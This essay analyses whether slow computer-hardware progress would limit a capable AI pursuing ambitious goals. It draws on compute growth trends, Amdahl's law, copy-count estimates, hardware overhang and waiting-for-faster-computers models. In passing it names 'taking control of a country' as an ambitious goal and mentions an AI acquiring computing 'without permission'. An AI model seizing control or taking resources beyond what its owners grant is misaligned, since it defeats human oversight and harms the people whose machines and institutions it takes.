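# Would slow progress in computer hardware hold back a capable AI with ambitious goals?

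## What hardware progress means and how fast it is going

Computer hardware is the physical equipment that runs programs: the processors, the memory, the links between them, and the buildings and power supplies they need. For about sixty years it has improved faster than almost any other technology. An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software, so how much it can calculate in a day depends on its hardware.

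The question of whether slow hardware progress would hold back such an AI can be read in at least three ways, and the answers may differ. First, the world may have too little computing now for the AI to get properly started. Second, existing machines may be enough for a start, but the AI's abilities may grow only as fast as the supply of computing does, so slow hardware progress would hold it back. Third, computing may not be scarce, but the AI might do best to wait if much better computers are on the way. In this last case, fast hardware progress would cause the delay, because it makes waiting worthwhile.

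"Capable AI" here means a system that does the intellectual work its goal requires, such as research, engineering, planning or negotiation, at least as well as skilled human professionals would. An "ambitious goal" is one that requires large changes in the world or a great deal of new knowledge, enough to keep a big organisation busy for years. Examples include eradicating a disease, building an industry from nothing and taking control of a country. The hardware question depends on the size of the goal, not on whether the goal is good or bad.

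"Hold back" needs pinning down as well. A bottleneck is an input whose shortage limits the result, so that more of the other inputs adds little. The test is to ask whether one more unit of this input would speed things up. Economists have a graded version of the test, the elasticity, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use to study how AI might accelerate AI research. It is the percentage change in an output $Y$ that follows from a one-percent change in an input $X$, with the other inputs held fixed:

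$$\varepsilon_{Y,X} = \frac{\partial \log Y}{\partial \log X}$$

Suppose each experiment in a laboratory takes one researcher and 100 chips for a day. With 10 researchers and 500 chips, the laboratory can run five experiments a day, and half the researchers sit idle. Another 100 chips would increase both the number of chips and the number of experiments by 20 percent, so the elasticity of experiments with respect to chips is 1. Another researcher would add no experiments, so the elasticity with respect to researchers is 0. Chips are the bottleneck until the laboratory has 1,000 of them. Beyond that, researchers are the bottleneck, and more chips would add no experiments.

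The example is extreme because neither input can substitute for the other. Real researchers who are short of chips design smaller experiments, and then the elasticity falls somewhere between 0 and 1. So hardware tends to be a bottleneck to some degree, measured by the elasticity, and that degree changes as the supply of hardware changes. Cunningham and colleagues list five inputs to AI research that could run short. Two are human labour and data, and the other three are hardware: the computing used for experiments, for training new models, and for running AI systems while they do the research.

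### Five quantities behind the name "Moore's law"

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later cofounded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and he forecast ten more years of the same. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. Strictly, Moore's law refers only to the number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. People also use the name for trends in the price of computing, its energy use, the speed of processors and the total amount of computing in the world. For decades this loose usage did little harm, because smaller transistors were also cheaper and faster, and all these quantities improved together. Now one of them barely changes while another more than doubles every year.

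Transistor density is the quantity Moore had in mind. To fit twice as many transistors into the same area, manufacturers have to shrink each side of a transistor to about 0.71 of its former length. The magazine Asterisk, in an essay written soon after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, found that density in the best available chips was still growing exponentially, but that the cost of a transistor had stopped falling in 2011 and had risen since. A buyer with unlimited money still got the benefit of Moore's law. A buyer with a fixed budget no longer got cheaper transistors out of it. (The same essay put the physical limits of shrinking at around 2030, a matter for the later section on making chips.)

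Price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, did not also stall in 2011. This is partly because AI mostly needs one kind of arithmetic, the multiplication of large tables of numbers, and designers can build chips that do little else. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on computing and AI, divided the total speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025 by what buyers had paid for them. After adjusting for inflation, this figure grew by about 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval: 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years.

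Growth was very uneven. Price-performance rose by 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the dominant supplier. Three years with only one big changeover are weak evidence of a trend, but a longer comparison from the same data supports it. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost at its launch in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as fast, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much speed. Over nine years, that again comes to about 49 percent a year. An older Epoch AI analysis, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, estimated a doubling time of 2.1 years for AI chips. The newer estimate's range, 1.4 to 2.3 years, includes that figure, so the pace may not have picked up.

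Energy efficiency, the computing speed per watt, determines how much computing a given power station can support. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the efficiency of complete installations, including cooling, improved by 34 percent a year between 2019 and 2025. Nearly all of that improvement came from newer chips, because cooling and power conversion already wasted little energy.

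The speed at which a single processor works through one step after another more or less stopped improving twenty years ago. The clock of a personal computer ticked about 5 million times a second in 1981 and about 2 billion times a second in 2000, then levelled off at around 3.5 billion. Asterisk dates the plateau to 2004. Until then, shrinking a transistor had also cut its power use in proportion, so engineers could raise the clock speed with each generation without overheating the chip. At very small sizes, transistors began to leak current, and shrinking them no longer cut power use in proportion. Manufacturers responded by putting more processors side by side, and an AI chip has a very large number of them.

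The total speed of chips has kept climbing. Epoch AI measures growth of 36 percent a year in the number of 16-bit operations that AI chips perform per second, which doubles the number every 2.3 years (16 bits is a common level of numerical precision in AI work). This is growth in throughput, the amount of work a chip completes when it can do thousands of things at once. A task made of one long chain of steps, each of which needs the result of the step before, gains far less from it.

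Installed computing capacity, the total speed of all the AI chips in use, has grown fastest of all. It is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of one H100, the Nvidia chip that dominated sales in 2023 and 2024. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world total had passed 15 million by January 2026. Epoch AI estimated from sales records that capacity had been growing 3.3-fold per year since 2022 (90 percent interval 2.7 to 4.1), a doubling every seven months. That often-quoted figure is an average that includes a boom. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that capacity grew roughly 6-fold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, a doubling every nine months, and this lower rate is the better guide to the present.

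Both rates describe the chips added each quarter, not the total stock. If additions grow at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. After a boom, however, the stock grows faster than additions for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. These estimates imply that the stock nearly quadrupled in 2024. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold per year, the stock would grow about 2.7-fold in 2026. None of these figures accounts for retired chips or the lag between sale and first use, though with growth this fast, retirements make little difference.

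All of these estimates count only arithmetic, which is just part of what a computer does. Asterisk reported that over twenty years the peak speed of calculation had grown 90,000-fold, but the peak speed at which memory delivers data had grown only 30-fold, so expensive chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A newer index is meant to measure the capacity for running AI systems on long, many-step tasks, and it takes memory and the links between chips into account. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity measured this way grew 4.6-fold in a year in which arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. For these tasks, at least, the arithmetic figure seems to understate recent progress.

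How long a given improvement takes follows directly from the growth rate. If a quantity grows by a factor $g$ each year, it needs

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln g}$$

years to grow a hundredfold. At 3.3-fold per year that is 4.61 / 1.19, or about 3.9 years. At Moore's pace, a hundredfold increase takes 6.64 doublings of two years each, or about 13.3 years.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to a hundredfold increase |
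|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 1.41× (Moore's law) | 2 years | 13.3 years |
| Price-performance | 1.49× (Epoch AI, 2023–2025) | 1.7 years | 11.5 years |
| Energy efficiency of AI hardware | about 1.4× (Epoch AI) | 2.1 years | 13.7 years |
| Speed of a single processor | about 1× since 2004 (Asterisk) | none | out of sight |
| Installed capacity, rate since 2022 | 3.3× (Epoch AI) | 7 months | 3.9 years |
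| Installed capacity, rate since 2024 | 2.5× (Epoch AI) | 9 months | 5.0 years |

The relevant row of the table depends on the AI's circumstances. For an AI with a fixed budget for buying chips, it is the price-performance row, and a hundredfold improvement would take more than eleven years. An AI with a fixed power supply is limited by energy efficiency. The last two rows apply only to an AI whose share of the world's computing stays constant as the total grows, and to keep that share, it or its owners must spend much more money every year.

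### How much of the growth is money

Computing capacity can grow faster than price-performance only because people keep buying more hardware. The clearest breakdown of growth into more chips and faster chips comes from Pilz and colleagues, who assembled data on about 500 AI supercomputers and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Between 2019 and 2025, the speed of these leading machines grew 2.5-fold per year, with the number of chips and the speed of each chip both growing 1.6-fold per year. Speed per chip rises more slowly across the whole market because the leading machines get the newest chips first. In 2019 the fastest machine was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 27,648 chips. In March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by the AI company xAI, with 200,000. Colossus is over 50 times as fast as Summit because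 it has about seven times as many chips, each about seven times as fast.

The hardware cost of the leading machines rose 1.9-fold per year, while their speed rose 2.5-fold. Growth factors multiply, so the fair way to divide them is by their logarithms, and ln 1.9 / ln 2.5 is 0.70. By this measure, roughly 70 percent of the growth in speed came from higher spending and 30 percent from getting more speed per dollar. An even split between money and technology would give technology too much credit, because the better chips also cost more. Power needs doubled every year as well, so gains in energy efficiency fell far short of offsetting the growth.

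The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and record machines are not typical. But Epoch AI's sales data allow the same calculation for the whole market, by adding up spending on each type of chip, weighted by its speed per dollar. The products in the last column are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Period | Growth in spending | Growth in speed per dollar | Growth in computing speed sold |
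|---|---|---|---|
| First to last quarter of 2023 | 4.1× | 0.98× | 4.0× |
| Last quarter of 2023 to last quarter of 2024 | 2.5× | 1.4× | 3.6× |
| Last quarter of 2024 to last quarter of 2025 | 1.6× | 1.8× | 2.8× |
| Whole period | 15.9× | 2.5× | 40× |

Over the whole period, quarterly spending rose from about $3.8 billion to about $60 billion in 2025 dollars, which accounts for three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale. In 2023, all of the growth came from higher spending, and buyers got slightly less speed per dollar at the end of the year than at the start. By 2025, better chips were contributing somewhat more than extra spending. The common view that the growth comes purely from spending therefore fits 2023 much better than 2025. Part of this change is surely due to the timing of the Blackwell changeover, and comparisons between single quarters are noisy, so it would be a mistake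 to extrapolate.

The figures for OpenAI alone look similar. Epoch AI estimates that the company tripled the power capacity of its data centers in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about 4-fold per year. Better hardware therefore increased computing power per watt by a factor of about 1.3 per year.

"Slow hardware progress" could mean that chips stop getting better while investment keeps growing, or that chips keep improving while investors lose interest or run into limits on factories, power or money. Judging by the past few years, the second would slow the growth of computing capacity more. If spending froze at its present level and price-performance kept its recent trend, yearly additions to capacity would grow by about 49 percent instead of 150 percent.

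Even if hardware progress stopped completely, it would take several years for growth in installed computing capacity to fall to a rate that most people would call slow. Installed capacity tripled in 2025, so two thirds of what existed at the end of that year had been added during it. If factories had repeated their 2025 output from then on, making the same chips in the same numbers, capacity would still have grown by two thirds in 2026 and doubled within eighteen months, ignoring retired chips.

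### Effective compute

What an AI can do with its machines also depends on the software. Two programs may reach the same result, one with a thousandth of the calculation that the other needs, and owning the better program is then much like owning a thousand times as many chips. The standard way to put both on one scale is effective compute, which is physical computing multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

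$$\text{effective compute} = \text{physical computing} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing a program needs to reach a given level of performance. For training, the process that produces an AI model, Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the computing required to reach a fixed level of capability. If a level that used to take 1,000 units of computing now takes 250, efficiency has risen 4-fold. A developer who also has 2.5 times as much hardware as before then has ten times the effective compute.

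Effective compute depends on which "given level of performance" is chosen. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold drop between 2019 and 2026 in the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. But GPT-2 is an old and rather easy target, and they warn that efficiency gains can depend on the scale at which they are measured. A 4-fold gain on one task may be a 2-fold gain on another, or no gain. Effective compute is therefore a useful summary for a stated purpose, but a poor guide when applied to a different one.

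### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, who designed mainframe computers at IBM, asked how much faster a job would run on many processors when only some of the work could be shared out among them. Let $p$ be the fraction of the original running time that has to proceed step by step, and let $n$ processors divide the rest equally. The speedup is

$$S(n) = \frac{1}{p + \dfrac{1-p}{n}}$$

$S$ never exceeds $1/p$, however large $n$ becomes. If a tenth of the job can't be split among processors, the job can't run more than ten times as fast, no matter how many processors it uses. The formula also holds outside computing, for any task in which one part speeds up by a factor of $n$ and the rest takes as long as before.

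A drug project that lasts 100 weeks might spend 80 of them on calculation and 20 waiting for cells to grow in a dish, so that $p$ is 0.2. With ten times the computing, the calculation takes 8 weeks and the whole project takes 28. With a hundred times the computing the project takes 20.8 weeks, and with unlimited computing it takes 20. The first tenfold increase saves 72 weeks and the next saves about 7. At the growth rate of 2.5-fold per year given above, computing capacity grows about a hundredfold in five years, which would make this project 4.8 times as fast.

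The bottleneck test leads to the same conclusion. For a small improvement, the elasticity of the project's speed with respect to computing power equals the share of the project's time spent on computing. That share is 80 percent at the start, so 1 percent more computing power makes the project about 0.8 percent faster. After the hundredfold increase, the share is under 4 percent, so computing is no longer the bottleneck, although nothing about the cells has changed.

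Amdahl's formula assumes a job of fixed size, and that assumption is open to attack. The computer scientist John Gustafson observed that people who get bigger machines usually take on bigger problems. If the step-by-step part stays the same size while the rest expands to fill the machines, the amount of work done in the original time grows by a factor of

$$p + (1-p)\,n$$

With a hundred times the computing, the drug project could do 80.2 times as much work in the same 100 weeks. The team could screen about a hundred times as many candidate molecules on the computer and still spend 20 weeks growing cells. If the difficulty lay in finding a promising molecule among millions, the project could benefit from nearly all of the extra hardware. But a team that already had its molecule and needed to know what it does to living cells would still have to wait the 20 weeks.

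## What a capable AI could do with the computers that already exist

Suppose the world already has a thousand times as much computing as an AI needs. Installed capacity has recently grown 2.5-fold per year, so a thousandfold surplus equals about seven and a half years of growth at that rate. The surplus equals more years if growth is slower, and at 49 percent a year, the rate at which price-performance improves, it equals about 17. Even if hardware progress stopped completely, such an AI would have plenty of room to expand for a long time.

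Whether such a surplus exists depends on how much computing power one working AI needs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock of AI computing power in May 2026 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, but it is easiest to start with the cluster that trained the AI, which is much smaller.

### How many copies the training cluster can run

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. The model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Producing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ FLOP per token, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Training needs about three times as much per token, because after each prediction the computer also calculates how to adjust every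 parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction. Training on $D$ tokens therefore takes about $6ND$ FLOP.

If training lasted $T$ seconds, the cluster must have delivered $6ND/T$ FLOP per second. One copy of the finished model, writing $v$ tokens per second, uses $2Nv$. So the cluster can run

$$\frac{6ND/T}{2Nv} = \frac{3D}{Tv}$$

copies at once. The number of parameters cancels out. A bigger model costs more to run, but training it in the same time also took a proportionally bigger cluster.

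If a model trained on 15 trillion tokens over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the cluster that trained it could then run about 520,000 copies, each writing 10 tokens per second. That is about 450 words a minute, which is faster than most people read. Together, the copies would write 5.2 million tokens per second.

A 2024 post, *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, reached a similar result from the speed of actual chips. One H100 can produce about 2,000 tokens per second with a model the size of Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained on a cluster of about 24,000 chips. That cluster could run 1.2 million copies at 40 tokens per second each, for a total of 48 million tokens per second, nine times the figure above. The formula gives the same output if training on 15 trillion tokens takes the cluster 11 days instead of 100. The result therefore depends heavily on the size of the cluster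 relative to the training run.

Developers should be able to run more copies of a model that took more computing to train. Finnveden (2023), in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, assumed that developers increase the training data in step with the number of parameters, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Training computing then grows with the square of the number of parameters, so a training run a hundred times as large yields ten times as many copies. He estimated that a model trained for a year on a quarter of the AI chips in the world at the time could process at least 23 million tokens per second on the same chips, enough for about 500,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each.

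The result depends on today's models needing enormous amounts of data. An AI that could learn from just a billion tokens, and still took the same cluster 100 days to train, would have to be 15,000 times as large, and the cluster could run only about 35 copies of it. Finnveden said his own estimate holds as long as AI does not learn to get much more out of each token.

### Why the real number is lower

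The formula covers only arithmetic, but memory also limits the number of copies. Copies that run on the same group of chips can share one set of parameters, but each needs its own memory for notes on the text it has read so far. Suppose these notes take a third of a megabyte per token, which is plausible for a model with 70 billion parameters. A copy with 100,000 tokens in view, about the length of a novel, then needs 33 gigabytes. Eight linked H100s have 640 gigabytes. After the parameters take up about 140, there is room for 15 copies, or roughly two per chip, compared with 50 per chip in the Llama estimate. On these assumptions, the total falls from 1.2 million copies to 45,000.

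Shorter texts and compressed notes would bring the number back up. Long texts also add arithmetic that the formula leaves out, since the model has to relate each new token to all the earlier ones. Finnveden thought that many of the world's other chips had too little memory to run large models efficiently.

Reasoning may require a bigger correction. Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and a developer can also have many copies try the same problem and keep the best result. If matching one skilled professional takes 1,000 tokens per second in total, the cluster's 5.2 million tokens per second could do the work of 5,200 professionals. Finnveden expected the first AIs that rival human researchers to make up for weaker individual steps with long chains of thought, many attempts and tasks split into small pieces. A "copy" in the formula is therefore a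 stream of text at a certain speed, and it may take a hundred of them to do one person's job.

Some corrections raise the number. Developers can run a model at lower numerical precision than they trained it with, or train a smaller model to imitate it. Denain and Wu point out that the final training run is only the last step in a long series of experiments, so developers also have more chips than that run needed.

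Real deployments give a rough check. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, Reuters, September 2026) reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's main internal platform. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor.) That is about a seventeenth of 520,000. But this is one platform at one company, whose chips also serve customers and train new models, and the number of agents depends on how much work the staff hand over. So 30,000 is only a lower bound, and a poor guide to how many agents the same chips could run if they did nothing else.

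The same report mentions more than a billion agent decisions in August, or about one decision per agent every 80 seconds. At the formula's speed of 10 tokens per second, an agent could write 800 tokens in that time, which is at least compatible with this kind of work. There is thus a documented case of tens of thousands of copies running at once, but the figure of hundreds of thousands is still only calculated.

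### More copies or faster copies

Salamon (2011) listed speed and copying as separate advantages of software minds over biological ones. They are interchangeable in the formula, so the cluster can run 520,000 copies at 10 tokens per second or 52,000 at 100, but these two options are very different when it comes to finishing a project.

Amdahl's law shows by how much. Let $p$ again be the share of the work that has to proceed step by step, let $n$ copies divide up the rest, and let each copy think $s$ times as fast as before. If the AI does all of the work itself, the speedup is

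$$S = \frac{s}{p + \dfrac{1-p}{n}}$$

With $p$ at 1 percent and $s$ at 1, a thousand copies finish the project 91 times as fast as one copy. Adding the remaining 519,000 copies raises the speedup only to just under 100. If the developer instead makes every copy five times as fast and keeps a fifth as many, 104,000, the speedup is just under 500. The step-by-step part goes five times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before because total tokens per second are unchanged. By this calculation, an AI with a fixed set of machines should always run fewer, faster copies, as far as the machines allow.

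Existing chips can't speed up a single copy of an AI very much, because each token depends on the one before, and for each one the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory and exchange results at every layer. Finnveden put typical speeds in 2023 at 30 to 40 tokens per second and guessed at about 50 for well-optimised future models. Running each copy faster also means that the chips serve fewer copies at once and spend more of their time fetching parameters, so five times the speed takes more than five times the hardware per copy.

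A model can read much faster than it writes because it can take in a whole text at once. Finnveden suggested that an AI could use this to get around the limit on speed by splitting into ten copies, having each follow a different line of thought, and then letting every copy read what the others wrote, which would be almost instant. This works for problems with separate lines of thought, but not for a proof in which every step depends on the one before.

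Work that looks easy to divide may not be. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, distinguishes making goods from making discoveries. Twice the workers and machines can produce at least twice the goods by repeating the same process, but two teams that make the same discovery have produced little more than one team would. Extra researchers therefore help only if someone can find different useful tasks for them and combine the results.

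In Trammell's model, effective research effort is the smaller of the raw amount of effort and the amount that current methods of dividing and coordinating work can absorb. Better methods increase the amount that can be absorbed, and he gives Anthropic's teams of cooperating agents as an example. He expects a large one-time increase when AIs take over research from people, since copies can share code, notes and training without years of schooling. But finding better methods is itself research and takes time. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

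Experience inside AI companies fits this so far. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the nonprofit METR concluded from internal data that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That speedup is large for a big company but small next to 30,000 extra workers, and Anthropic's supply of chips probably also grew that year.

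Estimates differ on how much faster the human part would have to go. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress by making its staff more productive would take about a 40-fold uplift, roughly ten times what it had seen. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that 5-fold would be enough if every researcher worked five times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, the two estimates are closer than they sound, since a doubling implies that 37.5 percent of the process stays as slow as before if the acceleration is 5-fold, and 49 percent if it is 40-fold. But the law fits only roughly, because the Redwood post expects a 40-fold acceleration to give much more than a doubling, while a fixed 37.5 percent would limit the gain to 2.6-fold.

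### Hardware overhang

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. The first such system could then be copied many times very quickly. If the software instead arrives while it is still expensive to run, the number of copies grows only as hardware gets cheaper.

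In earlier forecasts, several researchers argued that computing power to match the human brain would become cheap within a few decades and that the software would follow within about two more, giving human-level AI before 2060. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, asked what would happen if the software proved harder to develop and hardware kept improving in the meantime. If the software took ten years longer than the hardware, and price-performance grew at its present 49 percent a year, a fixed sum would by then buy 54 times as much computing as the AI needed. After a fifty-year delay, it would buy hundreds of millions of times as much.

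Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) argues that if AI sets off a rapid transformation, an early one is likely to be slower and more predictable than a late one. An early AI would need a large share of the best hardware of its day, while a late one could immediately spread across cheap machines. This surplus of hardware, or overhang, builds up while AI software lags behind, so slower hardware progress during that time would make it smaller.

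Nick Bostrom discussed the overhang in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to the book, summarizes his argument that the growth of an AI's intelligence equals the effort that goes into improving it (which he calls optimization power) divided by how strongly the system resists improvement (recalcitrance). An overhang lowers recalcitrance because the AI can improve without new ideas, just by running on more machines. Bostrom concluded that a fast or medium-paced rise in intelligence was likely.

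In the same *Superintelligence 6* discussion, one reader objected that the hardware overhang had probably been used up already and was a one-off in any case. The objection is stronger now. Shulman and Sandberg pictured software lagging behind cheap hardware, but developers today train their best models on the largest clusters they can pay for. A new model therefore arrives as soon as the hardware for it does, and the other machines are already in use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* covers developers' complaints about usage limits.

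Developers also have a reason not to keep a large reserve of chips for running models. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives the example of a lab that uses 1 unit of computing to train a model and 100 to run it. If the lab used 10 units for training, it could offer the same quality with only 10 for running, and the total would fall from 101 units to 20. Labs that follow this reasoning use similar amounts of computing for training and for running models.

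Few chips stand idle, as the objection says, but an AI doesn't need idle chips to have a surplus, because its training cluster becomes free, at least in principle, on the day training ends. The new AI would have no surplus only if a single copy took up the whole cluster and processed 5.2 million tokens per second. Even if long texts cut the number of copies by a factor of 25, and it takes 100 copies to do one professional's work, the cluster could still do the work of about 200 professionals. (The two corrections overlap, so this estimate is probably too low.) The objection would hold if an AI reached professional level only by using thousands of times more computing per task than the formula assumes. That could happen with the first AI to reach a given level, which then couldn't run in large numbers until someone found methods that use less computing.

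There is more computing outside the training cluster, but it is harder to get because all of those machines are already used for other work, which a new AI would have to displace. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is more than eight times as much as Colossus, the fastest machine of March 2025, if each of its 200,000 chips counts as one H100. The world's stock is about a hundred times as much as Colossus.

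An overhang is also a one-off. Once an AI occupies all the machines it can get, it can do more only with new hardware or better software. Still, doubling the hardware may more than double output as long as prices don't fall, according to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*. A developer with twice the computing power can run twice as many copies and also train a better model that gets more out of each chip.

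### Whose machines they are

An AI can use only the share of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents that their owners grant it or that it can pay for, unless it takes more without permission. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that even OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing from cloud companies. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory typically get theirs from their parent companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

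An AI's share of computing also depends on what it is working on. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that about 6 percent of the computing Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. An AI working on a safety problem at Anthropic would have had about that share of the company's research computing to draw on, however large the world's total was.

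An AI that earns more per chip than current users do can outbid them, and Finnveden expected a large share of the world's computing to end up running human-level AI for that reason. The developer could buy more chips, customers could run the model on their own chips, or a government could seize the software. These routes all require contracts, money or force, and they take longer than copying a file.

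### When the surplus runs out

A surplus that is ample for today's AI may not be enough for a better one. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, built a simple model of this. It has a lower level of ability, which he calls artificial general intelligence, and an upper one, artificial superintelligence. The upper level needs $Q$ times as much computing as the lower. The headroom $F$ is the computing available, divided by the computing the lower level needs, at the moment when the software for the lower level is ready. Supply then grows exponentially at a rate $r$, so it is sufficient for the upper level once $F e^{rt}$ reaches $Q$, which takes

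$$t = \frac{\ln(Q/F)}{r}$$

years. Burtsev set $Q$ at 100 and $r$ at 0.25 a year, which means growth of about 28 percent a year. In the scenario he used, the software alone takes 11.8 years to get from the lower level to the upper one. Hardware causes a delay only if it takes longer than that. All times in the table start when the software for the lower level is ready.

| Headroom at the start | Enough hardware for the lower level | Enough hardware for the upper level | Delay to the upper level |
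|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | at once | after 10.1 years | none |
| 2 | at once | after 15.6 years | 3.8 years |
| 0.75 | after 1.2 years | after 19.6 years | 7.7 years |

With a headroom of 8, the hardware is ready almost two years before the software. With a headroom of 2, the lower level arrives on time, but the software for the upper level is ready before there is enough hardware to run it. With a headroom of 0.75, there isn't enough computing power even for the lower level, so both levels arrive late. Hardware delays the upper level if the headroom is below about 5.2.

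Burtsev's growth rate is far below the recent one. If supply grows 3.3-fold per year, as installed capacity has since 2022, $r$ is 1.19, and headroom grows from 2 to 100 in 3.3 years instead of 15.6. At the 2.5-fold annual growth since 2024, it takes 4.3 years. Either way, the hardware is ready long before the software, so it no longer causes a delay.

It comes back if the software moves faster. In two of Burtsev's other scenarios, AI speeds up AI research so strongly that the software gets from the lower level to the upper one in 2.7 years or in about five months. With a headroom of 2 and supply growing 3.3-fold per year, hardware would then hold up the upper level by 0.6 years in the slower of these scenarios and by 2.8 years in the faster one. Avoiding any delay takes a headroom of at least

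$$F = Q\,e^{-rT}$$

where $T$ is the time the software needs, in years. For a short enough $T$, the growth rate $r$ drops out, and only the stock at the start counts: the AI needs nearly 100 times the computing of the lower level on the first day.

Burtsev presents his numbers as illustrations, not estimates. The most important is $Q$, how many times more computing a superhuman AI would need than a human-level one, which nobody has measured. If $Q$ were 1,000, even the headroom of 8 would not be enough in his slow-growth case. Hardware would take 19.3 years to catch up, and superhuman AI would arrive seven and a half years late.

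## When it pays to wait for faster computers

In Burtsev's model, an AI is delayed until there is enough hardware to run its software. But even an AI that could start a computation today may do better to wait, because the same money will buy a faster computer next year. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) worked out when waiting is better. The paper is half a joke (according to its first footnote, it took two days to write), but its main result is sound.

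### The waiting formula

The buyer in their model has a fixed sum of money, buys one computer with it and keeps that computer until the job is done. Let $N$ be the time the job would take on a computer bought today, and $d$ the doubling time of price-performance, which Gottbrath and colleagues call Moore's law and set at 18 months. A computer bought after a wait of $s$ is $2^{s/d}$ times as fast, so the job finishes at

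$$t(s) = s + N\,2^{-s/d}$$

Each extra day of waiting adds a day to the first term. It also makes the computer slightly faster, which shortens the calculation by a fraction $\ln 2/d$ of its length (with $d$ in days). For a long calculation this saves more than a day, and for a short one it saves less. The two effects cancel out when the calculation takes exactly

$$t_c = \frac{d}{\ln 2}$$

which is 26 months for $d$ = 18 months. A job that would take less than 26 months on today's computer should therefore start at once. A longer job should start when computers have become fast enough to do it in 26 months. They have to become $N/t_c$ times as fast for that, so the best wait and the total time are

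$$s^* = t_c \ln\frac{N}{t_c}, \qquad t^* = t_c\left(1 + \ln\frac{N}{t_c}\right)$$

In the main example in Gottbrath and colleagues' paper, a job would take 41.2 months on today's computer. A buyer who waits 12 months for a faster computer and then calculates for 26 finishes 3.25 months earlier than by starting at once. Waiting too long cancels this gain. For a job of about 40 months, a buyer who waits 25 months finishes no earlier than by starting at once.

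Waiting saves far more time on larger jobs. A job that would take 100 years on today's computer can be finished in about 10.5 years by waiting 8.3 years, buying a faster computer and running the job on it for 2.2 years. Buying the computer a year too early or too late delays the finish by only two or three months.

### Large goals and slow progress

The table gives the time from now to the finish if the buyer starts at the best moment. The second row uses the recent growth in price-performance, about 49 percent a year.

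| Doubling time of price-performance | Threshold $t_c$ | 1-year job | 10-year job | 100-year job | 1,000-year job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 2.2 years | 1 year | 5.5 years | 10.5 years | 15.4 years |
| 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 1 year | 6.0 years | 11.8 years | 17.5 years |
| 3 years | 4.3 years | 1 year | 8.0 years | 17.9 years | 27.9 years |
| 10 years | 14.4 years | 1 year | 10 years | 42.4 years | 75.6 years |
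| No progress | none | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |

Slow progress does not delay the one-year job, which should start at once in every row. On the largest jobs, the total time grows almost in proportion to the doubling time. The elasticity of the total time with respect to the doubling time equals the share of the total that the buyer spends waiting, so it is zero for jobs below the threshold. For the 100-year job at a doubling time of 18 months, that share is 79 percent, so a doubling time 1 percent longer lengthens the total time by about 0.8 percent.

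Fast hardware progress can therefore give an AI a reason to wait, but it never makes the AI finish later. Faster progress can even shorten the best wait, which for the 100-year job is 13.6 years if price-performance doubles every three years and 8.3 years if it doubles every 18 months.

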